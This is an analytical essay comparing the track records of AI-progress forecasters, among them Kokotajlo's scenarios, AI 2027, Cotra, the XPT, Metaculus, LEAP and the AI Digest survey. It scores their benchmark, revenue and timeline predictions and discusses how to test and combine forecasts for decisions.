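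Forecasts of economic growth to 2030 are similarly cautious. According to *How fast is AI going to develop?* on Klement on Investing, Ezra Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists in AI or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. All the groups expected moderate AI progress to add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to yearly growth. Even with rapid progress, only people in the AI industry expected growth above 4% a year.

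These forecasts haven't had a real test yet. GDP growth and employment usually change slowly, so a forecaster who always predicts no change will be right in most years without knowing anything about AI. For now, though, AI companies' revenue supports the economists' forecasts. OpenAI and Anthropic were earning $105 billion a year by July 2026, about a third of 1% of an American economy of roughly $30 trillion. Their revenue could double again and still have little visible effect on national output.

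## How well small teams have forecast AI

Small expert teams have made far fewer forecasts that can be scored than Metaculus or the XPT. The best-known specialists have mostly published two long scenarios, a few lists of predictions, and a series of predicted dates that haven't arrived yet. The scenarios do contain dozens of checkable claims, though, and the specialists who wrote them expected much faster progress than most crowds did.

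### The 2021 essay

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year narrative forecast of AI. He guessed what would follow from the technology of the day, then wrote each later year as if his earlier guesses had come true. He did not assign probabilities to his predictions.

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) picked out 35 predictions for the first three years and graded them:

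| Year | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The evaluation printed totals of 8 and 6 in the last two columns, but its yearly figures add up to 9 and 7. Kokotajlo got 54% of the predictions fully right, or 67% with half credit for the ambiguous ones. For comparison, the State of AI Report, an annual review by an AI investor, made 69 predictions between 2018 and 2025 and graded 48% of them as hits, or 57% with half credit. Most of its predictions were for only a year ahead.

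A hit rate is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were. One of Kokotajlo's was that hype would build in 2022, which was easy to predict. But he also wrote that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, and a reader of the evaluation pointed to xAI's Grok-2, which took about 3 × 10^25. The evaluator also rated difficulty, and judged every clear miss to be at least somewhat speculative. The grades are rough. The evaluator spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Eli Lifland, who by then was Kokotajlo's colleague.

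Kokotajlo reviewed the essay in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had foreseen the main steps from text predictors to chatbots, then to models that write notes to themselves before answering, and then to groups of cooperating agents. He said he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years. He had also correctly expected no visible effect on GDP by 2026.

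His mistakes were mostly about society and industry. He expected a flood of AI propaganda and separate internets for rival political groups. He thought new factories would end the chip shortage in 2024, but it continued. He also expected developers to train agents on games such as Diplomacy, but they mostly used maths, coding and web research problems.

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, sees the same pattern and argues that politics and economics will increasingly determine what happens with AI, so a good record of forecasting technical progress will be less useful. This matters to anyone using the AI Futures Project's dates, because they still have to estimate the chance of a deliberate slowdown, and Kokotajlo's record gives little reason to defer to him on that.

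### Grading *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo's second story, *AI 2027*, came out in April 2025 and included more numbers than the first. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) explains how the group uses the story to forecast. If events roughly follow the story, the group estimates how fast they are happening compared with it, then adjusts the dates of the story's remaining events to match.

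In February 2026, they put the pace at about 65%. In the story, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, which is about 21 to 32 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, that becomes

21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months (late 2027)

32 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 49 months (mid-2029)

The authors then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which gave mid-2028 to mid-2030.

The table shows some of the results. The September 2026 comparison is from Todd.

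| | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company first worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |

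The scenario's revenue forecast for September 2026 was too low by more than 40%, even though critics had called the scenario science fiction. The leading company's revenue more than tripled in about nine months from the end of 2025, instead of roughly doubling as it did in the scenario.

Because the results were so mixed, the overall pace depends on the averaging method. Counting each of the 15 predictions equally gave a mean of 75% of the predicted pace and a median of 84%. The team preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Progress on time horizons was 104% of the predicted pace when compared with a typical run of the 2025 model, but 66% when compared with the faulty graph that the team had promoted.

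By August 2026, the team's estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%. Part of the rise may come from a change in which predictions the team counted. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* dropped old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where SWE-bench had been a clear miss, and the computing predictions for late 2025, which had mostly been on pace. Dropping old predictions makes sense for measuring the current pace, but it makes the two estimates not directly comparable.

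The same update also listed errors that can't be expressed as a pace. In the story, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026, but there was no sign that this had happened. The story's leading company also has much better security than OpenAI or Anthropic had achieved. The largest numerical error was in the forecast of how many people would name AI as an important public issue.

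Applying a single pace to the whole scenario also assumes that its later chapters are as accurate as its earlier ones. The predictions graded so far cover a period in which people still did most AI research. The chapters that made the scenario famous, in which AI takes over that research and quickly becomes superintelligent, have not yet been tested.

### How newspapers read the story

*AI 2027* was set in a year its authors considered among the most likely, though it was earlier than their medians. Lifland told Filan in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that the authors had tried to get the main points right, but had to invent details that were individually unlikely. They saw only about a 10% or 20% chance that AIs would develop the particular goals described in the story.

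A story made up entirely of the most likely events would not be realistic either. Lifland gave the example of a world in which something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month. Nothing extraordinary is always the best guess for the next month, but over the 32 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027, the chance of at least one such event is

1 − 0.97^32 ≈ 62%

An author who always wrote down the likeliest next step would leave out something that will probably happen.

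When the AI Futures Project published later dates in December 2025, several newspapers reported that it had pushed back its predicted date for doomsday. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* contrasted the scenario's date of 2027 with a new date of 2034 for superintelligence. The article also quoted Kokotajlo saying that the group's timelines were already longer than 2027 when the group published the scenario.

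The group responded with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). It mainly objected that reporters had compared an old mode with a new median or with a new model's output, which exaggerates the delay even if the forecaster's beliefs haven't changed. Some reporters had also attributed the results on the project's website to Kokotajlo, although they were based on Lifland's inputs. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

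AI 2027 made it easy to mistake the year in its title for its authors' median forecast. That year was the most visible number in the project, and it was earlier than any of the authors' medians. They published it alongside elaborate modelling and acknowledged that they had not displayed their old medians prominently. Lifland told Filan that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a great deal of rewriting, which is an understandable reason for keeping the date.

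### From later dates to much earlier ones

The clarification also collected the two men's past medians for AGI. It inferred some of the oldest ones from other statements.

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

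From 2021 to January 2026, Kokotajlo's median stayed between 2027 and the end of 2030. Lifland's fell by 29 years over about four years, then rose by four. In 2021 he discounted early dates because he thought people who believed in them were more likely to work on AI safety. He moved to 2050 in July 2022, after he and other forecasters badly underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. By January 2024 he had moved to 2038. He no longer remembers exactly why, but thinks it was probably because AI, including GPT-4, had improved faster than he expected.

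Both men moved later during 2025, mostly because they corrected and then replaced their model. The new one, published in December, put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one had. Their medians for the Automated Coder then moved earlier:

| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

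The April change was largely a response to news. METR had improved its measurements, and new models had kept to the fast trend. Both men shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. The AI Futures Project also pointed to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which was earning at an annual rate of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. In August, the forecast dates moved by only about half a year, and the authors said they felt somewhat more confident.

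METR published its report on Anthropic on 5 November. Five days later, Lifland and colleagues announced that they all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone than the Automated Coder, to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August, Kokotajlo had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030.

METR's estimates implied that progress at Anthropic was about 1.7 times as fast with AI's help as without it, which put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story. In February, the authors had listed this measure among those that were behind. One of them explained in a comment on Second Thoughts, a newsletter, that its very low score came mostly from a lower estimate of how much AI had been helping when the story began. This measure matters most to the story, but it is one of the hardest to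 observe, and its grade has changed with each new estimate.

### Good updating or ranges that were too narrow

Even the most aggressive of the team's August model distributions, which was based on Kokotajlo's inputs, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November.

Forecasters should respond to important evidence, and the team revised its forecast within days and explained why. METR's own staff had not expected the result either. The team had also revised its forecast in both directions over the previous year, which is reassuring, because a forecaster who always revises toward earlier dates should have predicted an earlier date from the start.

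Still, the change in Lifland's forecast was large. In August, he gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027 and 50% by January 2030. Interpolating between those points gives about 18% by the end of 2027. A Superhuman AI Researcher can't come before an Automated Coder, so he should have given it at most 18% by then too. In November he gave it more than 50%. To justify that rise, the new evidence would have to be at least 4.5 times as likely if the milestone arrives by the end of 2027 as if it doesn't.

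That is possible for a report based on 11 weeks inside a leading company. But METR said it would not have been surprised if overall progress were only 1.3 times as fast as before. If AI caused 80% of that smaller increase, it made progress only 1.24 times as fast, and the August model would look much better. OpenAI also published data on its own models in November, and Mother Jones reports that the company found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's. The two companies may really differ, but one noisy estimate from one company is weak evidence for a change this large.

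If METR's central estimate is right, the August ranges deserve suspicion. Suppose a reader thought in August that there was a 10% chance that the model's ranges were much too narrow, and that better ranges would have given this speed-up a 20% chance instead of 4%. After the report, the chance that the ranges were too narrow becomes

(0.1 × 0.20) ÷ (0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.04) ≈ 36%

One surprise doesn't prove that a forecaster is overconfident, because events with a 4% chance sometimes happen. But this one concerned AI's effect on its own development, which the model was built to predict, and it came three months after Lifland and colleagues had become more confident. They treated it as a failure of the model and looked for the cause, but reached no firm conclusion.

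The team probably started with ranges that were too narrow and updated in the right direction. Its November forecasts should also have wider ranges, because the team had not yet found out what was wrong with its model and still relied on it for some of the new dates. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction but worried that some people now expected superintelligence in 2027 by default. He advised equally against plans that work only if the crucial events happen in 2027 and plans that need more time than that.

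### Cotra's predictions for 2025

Ajeya Cotra's record is smaller, but she gave numbers in advance and did not judge the outcomes herself. On 13 December 2024, she answered a survey run by the forecasting organisation Sage about the state of AI at the end of 2025. The survey had five questions on benchmarks, four on OpenAI's risk categories, one on revenue and one on public concern about AI.

Cotra reports that she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, where OpenAI announced a jump from about 2% to about 24% a week after she answered. Her revenue forecast was much too low. She expected the leading companies' combined annualised revenue to grow from about $4.5 billion to $17 billion, and Sage put the result at $30.5 billion.

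She suspects that Sage's starting figure was wrong, since a friend who looked into it found about $6.4 billion. Her forecast implied growth of 17 ÷ 4.5 ≈ 3.8 times. Applied to the higher starting figure, that gives

3.8 × $6.4 billion ≈ $24 billion

Her forecast would then have been about 20% too low instead of 44%. If the friend was right, much of her largest error came from a number she took from the survey.

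Cotra's errors were the reverse of the usual pattern, in which people are said to underestimate progress on benchmarks and overestimate how useful AI is in practice. They are also a reason not to correct every specialist's forecast in the same direction. Raising all her forecasts to allow for general underestimation would have improved the one for revenue but made most of the benchmark ones worse.

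For 2026, she raised her median forecast of the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to $110 billion, with a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had nearly reached that median. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a mid-year check, describes how she also named five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of the year, and five harder ones at about 20%. One of the harder tasks was to write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. AI has already done this many times. If her probabilities were good, AI should be able to do about one of the five harder tasks by the end of the year, so this result doesn't suggest a mistake unless AI can do several of the others too.

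### What company leaders predicted

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By September, this was far from true across the software industry, though much closer to true inside Anthropic. Todd's rule of thumb is that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months. On that view, company leaders were too optimistic, but their forecasts were less wrong than those of superforecasters, who were too pessimistic.

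Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, correctly predicted in July 2025 that AI would advance rapidly in mathematics, which almost nobody else expected. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, called the forecast "pure fantasy". OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, according to Todd.

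Leaders' forecasts have been least accurate on AGI itself. Kokotajlo, who expects AGI sooner than most people do, told Collier that Amodei and several people Kokotajlo knew at OpenAI and Anthropic had overestimated the chance of it arriving by now.

Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 is almost due. Redwood Research expected it to have clearly failed by mid-2027, but its article also predicted that by early 2027 AI might make research engineering at the leading companies about twice as fast. If METR's November estimate of a 1.7-times speedup in overall progress is right, that prediction was probably too cautious, because doubling engineering speed alone would speed up overall progress by less than that. Redwood may therefore have underestimated progress, even if Anthropic overestimated it.

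These examples can't be used to calculate an average score for company leaders, because leaders make many predictions in interviews, usually without probabilities, and people remember the most extreme ones.

### Luck, selection and dates still to come

People are also more likely to remember forecasters who were right. *2025 in AI predictions* lists public predictions that have mostly been forgotten. One, posted on social media, was that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test across many subjects, by the end of 2025. The best score was 37.2%. If that person had been right, people might now be studying their other forecasts.

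Suppose a hundred people had written detailed stories about AI in 2021, and each had a 1% chance of doing as well as Kokotajlo by luck. The chance that at least one of them would have succeeded is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

If many people made forecasts like Kokotajlo's first essay, one could have been right by luck, and readers would have heard about that one. *AI 2027* is a useful check on this because Kokotajlo already had a reputation when he wrote it, so nobody picked it out afterwards for its accuracy. A lucky guesser would probably have done badly the second time. Progress has run at 70–90% of the pace *AI 2027* predicted, which is a good result and stronger evidence of skill than the first essay.

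*AI 2027* is only a second test, and like the first essay, it assumes that larger and better-trained language models will steadily become more useful. Once that happened, many of the first essay's 35 graded predictions were likely to come true together. *AI 2027*'s authors also did most of its grading themselves, deciding which predictions to count, how to average them and when to drop old ones. They published these choices and reported embarrassing misses, but an outside grader using rules fixed in 2025 would be more convincing.

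The dates that readers care about most can't be checked yet. *AI 2027* puts the arrival of a superhuman coder around March 2027, and the forecasts for a Superhuman AI Researcher can be scored at the end of that year, provided that nobody slows development and people can agree on whether one exists. Even then, a single result will be weak evidence of who forecasts better. If no Superhuman AI Researcher exists by then, someone who gave it a 60% chance gets a logarithmic score of ln(0.4) ≈ −0.92, and someone who gave it 20% gets ln(0.8) ≈ −0.22. If one does exist, the scores are −0.51 and −1.61.

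## Comparing teams and crowds on the same questions

Small teams and crowds have mostly answered different questions, so one side's better record may only mean that its questions were easier. In a few cases, specialists and larger groups have forecast the same or similar things.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The largest comparison is the survey on AI in 2025 that Cotra answered, which Sage ran through its website, AI Digest. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) report in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that 421 people took part between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025.

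Most participants came from AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, so they already followed AI. Epoch AI found that 73% said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of all participants expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of 2042 for almost the same event.

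| | When the survey was open | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = an expert's solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
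| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Two of the starting scores changed because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open.

The XPT's participants had expected too little progress on every AI benchmark. This crowd was nearly right on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. Its worst miss was on Cybench, partly because the organisers told respondents that the best score was 35% when a US government institute had already measured 45%. Some respondents also thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking.

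The revenue forecast was worse. Cotra was right to suspect the starting figure, which included an OpenAI number from August 2024, but that explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, which is still far too low. Cotra's forecast was almost the same as the crowd's, so her expertise didn't help much on this question.

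Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. About 87% of the ranges for RE-Bench and SWE-bench contained it, compared with 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue. The crowd's ranges were therefore about the right width for most benchmarks but much too narrow for revenue.

### Where the specialists ranked

Cotra came third and Peter Wildeford, a forecaster with a strong record, came 14th. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives the ranks of three of the project's staff among the 413 people scored: Jonas Vollmer was 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Kokotajlo was eighth among the 138 people who answered before the o3 announcement.

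If ranks were random and independent, the chance of three named people all finishing in the top tenth would be about one in a thousand. The three are colleagues who share many views, so they were likely to do well or badly together, but their ranks are still good evidence that they know more about near-term AI progress than the typical enthusiast. Another colleague, Eli Lifland, chose the scoring method and judged the outcomes, so he stayed anonymous on the leaderboard. Most of the outcomes were published scores, which left him little room for favouritism.

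The ranks compare individuals with each other, not with the crowd's median, which is usually hard to beat. Cotra overestimated progress on most of the benchmarks, and the median was nearly right on several of them. Her third place doesn't show whether her forecast was better than the median of the 421 people.

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than people who expected it later, but they were not more accurate. Their average score on the benchmark questions was −0.014, compared with +0.059 for the later group. Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, and the difference between the two averages was not statistically significant.

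Accurate benchmark forecasts don't establish that a forecaster's timeline is right, because people with later dates for human-level AI forecast the benchmarks just as well. The AI Futures Project remarked that the crowd was about right on benchmarks and had a median of 2030 for human-level AI, but called it naive to conclude from this that AI was on track for 2030. Two forecasters can expect the same scores but have timelines decades apart because they disagree about how much those scores matter. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, whose timelines differ mainly for that reason.

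### Five forecasts of FrontierMath

The crowd's median forecast for FrontierMath happened to be almost exactly right, at 40% against a result of 40.7%. It combined forecasts made before o3, whose median was about 30 points too low, with forecasts made afterwards, whose median was about 10 points too high. If the organisers had opened the survey a month later, they would have published a forecast of about 50%.

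LEAP asked its panel the same question in summer 2025. The table also includes Metaculus's forecast from February 2025, when 15 members had answered its question *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024).

| Group | When it answered | Median for end of 2025 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest respondents, before o3 | December 2024 | About 10% | About 30 points too low |
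| AI Digest respondents, after o3 | December 2024 to January 2025 | About 50% | About 10 points too high |
| Metaculus members | February 2025 | 66% | 25 points too high |
| LEAP experts | Summer 2025 | 31% | 10 points too low |
| LEAP's members of the public | Summer 2025 | 27% | 14 points too low |

All five groups forecast essentially the same test. FrontierMath had three tiers of difficulty when AI Digest ran its survey. Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, added a harder fourth tier in mid-2025, but LEAP told its panellists to ignore it.

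The starting scores differed. AI Digest's later respondents saw 24%, which came from OpenAI's own test of o3, while Epoch AI's highest score for that model was 18.7%. LEAP's panellists saw Epoch AI's score of 19% for a newer model. Epoch AI also measured the final result, so AI Digest's respondents started about five points too high. If they had started from Epoch AI's figure and expected the same improvement, they would have forecast about 45%, which is closer to the final result than LEAP's forecast.

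LEAP's experts had up to six months more information and still underestimated progress. By August, soon after they answered, a Google model had scored 29%, so nearly all the progress they expected by the end of the year had already happened. But their forecasts did allow for a result as high as the actual one. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 25% chance of a score above 41.3%, which is just over the actual result.

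The longer-range forecasts look less accurate. LEAP's experts expected a best score on FrontierMath of 55% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030, while the public expected 38% and 50%. Todd puts the best score at 94% in September 2026. Epoch AI has since revised the benchmark, which now has 295 problems according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, so the 94% may not be for exactly the set LEAP's panellists had in mind. The revision is unlikely to explain a gap that large. In early 2026, Cotra wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she expected about 80% by the end of the year. Her forecast was much closer, but she already knew the 2025 result.

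Todd says his LEAP forecast of 32% was for the end of 2026, which would make it a miss of more than 60 points. But LEAP's forecast dates were 1 January of 2026, 2028 and 2031, so he was probably answering about the end of 2025, in which case he missed by only nine points.

### Participants or format

These cases give some idea of whether the people or the format matters more. On Metaculus, two groups answered the same question, *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st*. The first five members to answer, in December 2024, had a median forecast of 79.8%. Two months later, ten people from a Harvard student group on AI safety answered a copy of the question (2025), and their median was 94.2%. The result was 80.9%, below even the students' lower quartile of 90.5%. The two medians were 14 points apart even though the website and the scoring were the same.

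LEAP shows the same thing with much larger groups. Its experts and members of the public saw identical questions and background information, but their median forecasts for FrontierMath in 2030 were 25 points apart.

Changing the format but keeping similar forecasters seems to matter less. After o3, AI enthusiasts overestimated FrontierMath both in AI Digest's one-off survey and on Metaculus. Traders on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, a market with few participants, at one point gave a 59% chance to a score of at least 50%. Neither Metaculus's scoring nor Manifold's prices prevented an error that these small groups shared.

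The date of a forecast can matter more than whether experts or the public made it. When Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* had only five forecasters on FrontierMath, their median was 14%. By February the median was 66%, and the o3 announcement is the obvious explanation. That rise of 52 percentage points is larger than any difference between experts and the public in these examples.

A late forecast can also look more skilful than it is. In June 2025, the median forecast of the 11 people who had answered Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* (2024) was 72.3%, and the result was 72.6%. AI Digest's respondents had forecast 60%, but they answered about half a year earlier, before AI scores had risen about halfway from the starting score to 60%. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July, so neither group was forecasting exactly the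 test that settled the question.

The evidence so far suggests that who takes part and what they know affect a forecast more than whether they answer a survey, use a platform or trade on a market. This evidence is weak because several of the groups had 15 people or fewer. Who took part mostly affected the direction of the errors. AI Digest's later respondents and LEAP's experts both missed the FrontierMath result by about ten points, but one group was too high and the other too low.

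### Timelines from shared material

All these questions resolved within a year or so. For dates of advanced AI, the best chance of a direct comparison is the timeline forecast published with *AI 2027*. Professional forecasters at FutureSearch gave dates for a superhuman coder separately from the specialists Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic. Both groups used the same milestone and shared material, so different definitions can't explain any disagreement between them. But shared material can produce shared mistakes, such as the errors that titotal later found in the forecast's model. Nobody can say which group was more accurate, because no superhuman coder exists yet.

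Another comparison concerns the inputs to a forecast. In 2023, Epoch AI published its Direct Approach model, which resembles Cotra's biological anchors but estimates the computing power needed for transformative AI from trends in how AI models improve with scale. Some of the XPT's questions in 2022 had covered similar inputs, and Hadshar put the answers into Epoch AI's model to see what dates it would produce.

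| | Epoch AI | XPT superforecasters | XPT experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million (2023) | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) |
| Yearly growth in that cost | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Yearly improvement in algorithms | 1.6–4.5x | 1.2–1.6x | 1.4–1.7x |
| Median date from the model | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Chance by 2070 from the model | 76% | 53% | 65% |
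| Group's own estimate for 2070 | – | 3.8% | 16% |

Growth in spending made the most difference to the dates. At 11% a year, the cost of the largest training run would nearly triple in ten years. At 34% it would grow 19-fold, and at 91% more than 600-fold. One XPT team argued that training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for several years. Another wondered whether the recent spending was just researchers showing off, and whether companies would soon spend more sensibly.

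Later estimates are closer to Epoch AI's. Thomas Kwa's 2026 model assumes that training compute grows 2.6-fold a year. If the price of computation halves every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed, it falls by a factor of about 1.32 a year, so spending has to grow by a factor of

2.6 ÷ 1.32 ≈ 2.0

That is growth of almost 100% a year, which is above the top of Epoch AI's range, as is Kwa's fivefold yearly gain in software efficiency. These figures are specialists' assumptions, not audited costs, but the XPT's ranges are so much lower that they were probably wrong about the following few years.

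The XPT's spending figures are averages up to 2050, while Epoch AI extrapolated from recent growth. Spending could not keep growing by 91% a year for that long. Starting from $60 million, a single training run would cost about $1,300 trillion after 26 years, more than ten times the world's yearly output. Somebody who correctly expected a boom followed by a plateau would also have given a low average. The XPT's question about algorithms covered image recognition but not language models. Epoch AI could also use research that came out after the XPT closed.

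The last two rows of the table help explain why the forecasts differ. Replacing Epoch AI's inputs to the model with the superforecasters' lowers the chance of transformative AI by 2070 from 76% to 53%. The superforecasters' own estimate was 3.8%, so the inputs account for 23 points of a 72-point gap. For the experts, the inputs account for 11 points of a 60-point gap. The groups' own estimates were for a year of record economic growth, which may require more than the computing power to train a capable AI. Still, most of the disagreement seems to be about whether such a model is a good guide to the future, so better data on spending would settle only the smaller part.

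### Todd's ranking

In October 2026, Todd reviewed the previous 18 months and ranked several kinds of forecaster. He judged that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

Todd's rule for the leaders is that what they promised in six months took six to 18, so the wait was up to three times as long as they said. LEAP's experts expected in summer 2025 that FrontierMath scores would take about five and a half years to reach 75%, but the best model had passed that by September 2026, about 14 months later. Their estimate was more than four times too long, which supports Todd's ranking on this one benchmark.

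The comparison is less convincing as a general ranking because company leaders chose what to predict, while LEAP's panellists had to answer whatever the organisers asked. LEAP's experts and superforecasters also gave similar answers on most questions, including FrontierMath in 2025, so how those two groups rank depends on the few questions where they differed.

The ranking also depends on the period. During 18 months of unexpectedly fast progress, anyone who always predicted fast progress would do well, with or without good reasons. AI Digest's respondents had very early timelines and still overshot on SWE-bench, and company leaders predicted AGI too early. If progress slowed in 2027, the ranking could reverse even if nobody's forecasting skill had changed.

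### What a fair test needs

A fair comparison would start with identical questions that use the same version of each test and the same source of measurements. Traders on Manifold argued at length about whether to accept OpenAI's own FrontierMath score of 32% for a small model. One trader said this score was more than double Epoch AI's figure. AI Digest had a similar problem with questions about OpenAI's risk ratings. After OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, the organisers said the question on biological and chemical weapons would resolve as ambiguous, but they later resolved it as "yes". The median forecast had been 30%, so a question that would otherwise not have been scored counted as a miss.

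Everyone should also answer on the same day. If that isn't possible, the organisers can limit the comparison to forecasts made at about the same time. Whether everyone should have the same information depends on the purpose of the comparison. To find out which group has better judgement, organisers should give both the same briefing. A ministry deciding whose forecasts to buy should let a small team use its contacts and private data, since those are part of what it would be paying for.

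To measure the effect of expertise separately from the effect of method, a study would need both specialists and generalists to use each method. Organisers could randomly assign half of each group to forecast alone on a platform, and the other half to small teams with several weeks to build a model. At present, nearly all the people who build models are specialists, and LEAP's experts spend only a few minutes on each question. If a small team beats LEAP, nobody can tell whether the reason is knowledge, time or the model.

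The hardest requirement to meet is having enough independent outcomes. Without them, even a contest on common questions can be inconclusive. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters from Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs. The professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question, a gap so small compared with the variation between questions that it could easily have been chance.

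AI questions are worse because their outcomes are so closely linked. Suppose that the two groups' score differences on any two questions from the same year have a correlation of 0.2. Then 40 questions are worth only

40 ÷ (1 + 39 × 0.2) ≈ 4.5

independent ones, and no number of extra questions from that year can raise the total above 5. If the organisers instead ask five questions a year for eight years, each year is worth 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.2) ≈ 2.8 independent questions. The same 40 questions are then worth about 22, provided that the years are independent of each other. That is much better evidence, but people who need to choose a forecaster now can't wait eight years for it. Mixing benchmarks with questions on revenue, chip supply and regulation would help sooner, because a single new model is less likely to decide them all.

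Organisers should also compare both groups' forecasts with a simple trend extrapolation, to see whether either group improves on it. They have to choose the extrapolation method before the results are known, because the choice can make the same forecast look good or bad. According to Murphy and colleagues, the best FrontierMath score rose from about 1% in June 2024 to 19% in April 2025. Continuing in a straight line, at 1.8 points a month, gives 34% for the end of 2025. Multiplying the odds by the same factor each month, which often suits benchmarks better, gives 77%. The actual result was 40.7%. LEAP's experts forecast 31%, which was slightly worse than the straight line but much better than the second method.

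## Choosing and combining methods for a decision

Nobody has yet fairly compared small teams with crowds, but people still have to act on forecasts. They rarely have to rely on one source, because most decisions depend on several quantities, and different methods suit different ones.

### Working back from the decision

The first step is to write down the decision and the last date for making it. Suppose a ministry must decide by March 2027 whether to set up an emergency unit to inspect AI companies. The unit would cost $30 million. Officials think it would prevent $100 million of harm if an Automated Coder arrives by the end of 2028, and nothing otherwise. (The ministry and its figures are invented.) If p is the chance of an Automated Coder by then, the unit is worth its cost when

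p × $100 million > $30 million, so p > 30%

A forecast matters to this ministry only if it could move p across 30%. For example, news that raises p from 25% to 35% changes the decision, but a larger rise from 60% to 80% does not.

The second step is to list the quantities that could move the forecast across that line, or move the line itself. The ministry's list might be:

- how much AI speeds up coding at the leading companies by mid-2027
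- how large that speed-up has to be before AI can replace the coders
- the chance that governments or companies deliberately slow development
- how much harm the unit would really prevent

The last item may deserve the most work, even though it isn't a forecast about AI progress. If the unit would prevent $300 million of harm, the threshold falls to 10%, and a dispute over whether the chance is 20% or 60% no longer affects the decision.

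The third step is to give each quantity to the method most likely to improve on the ministry's own guess before March.

### Which method for which quantity

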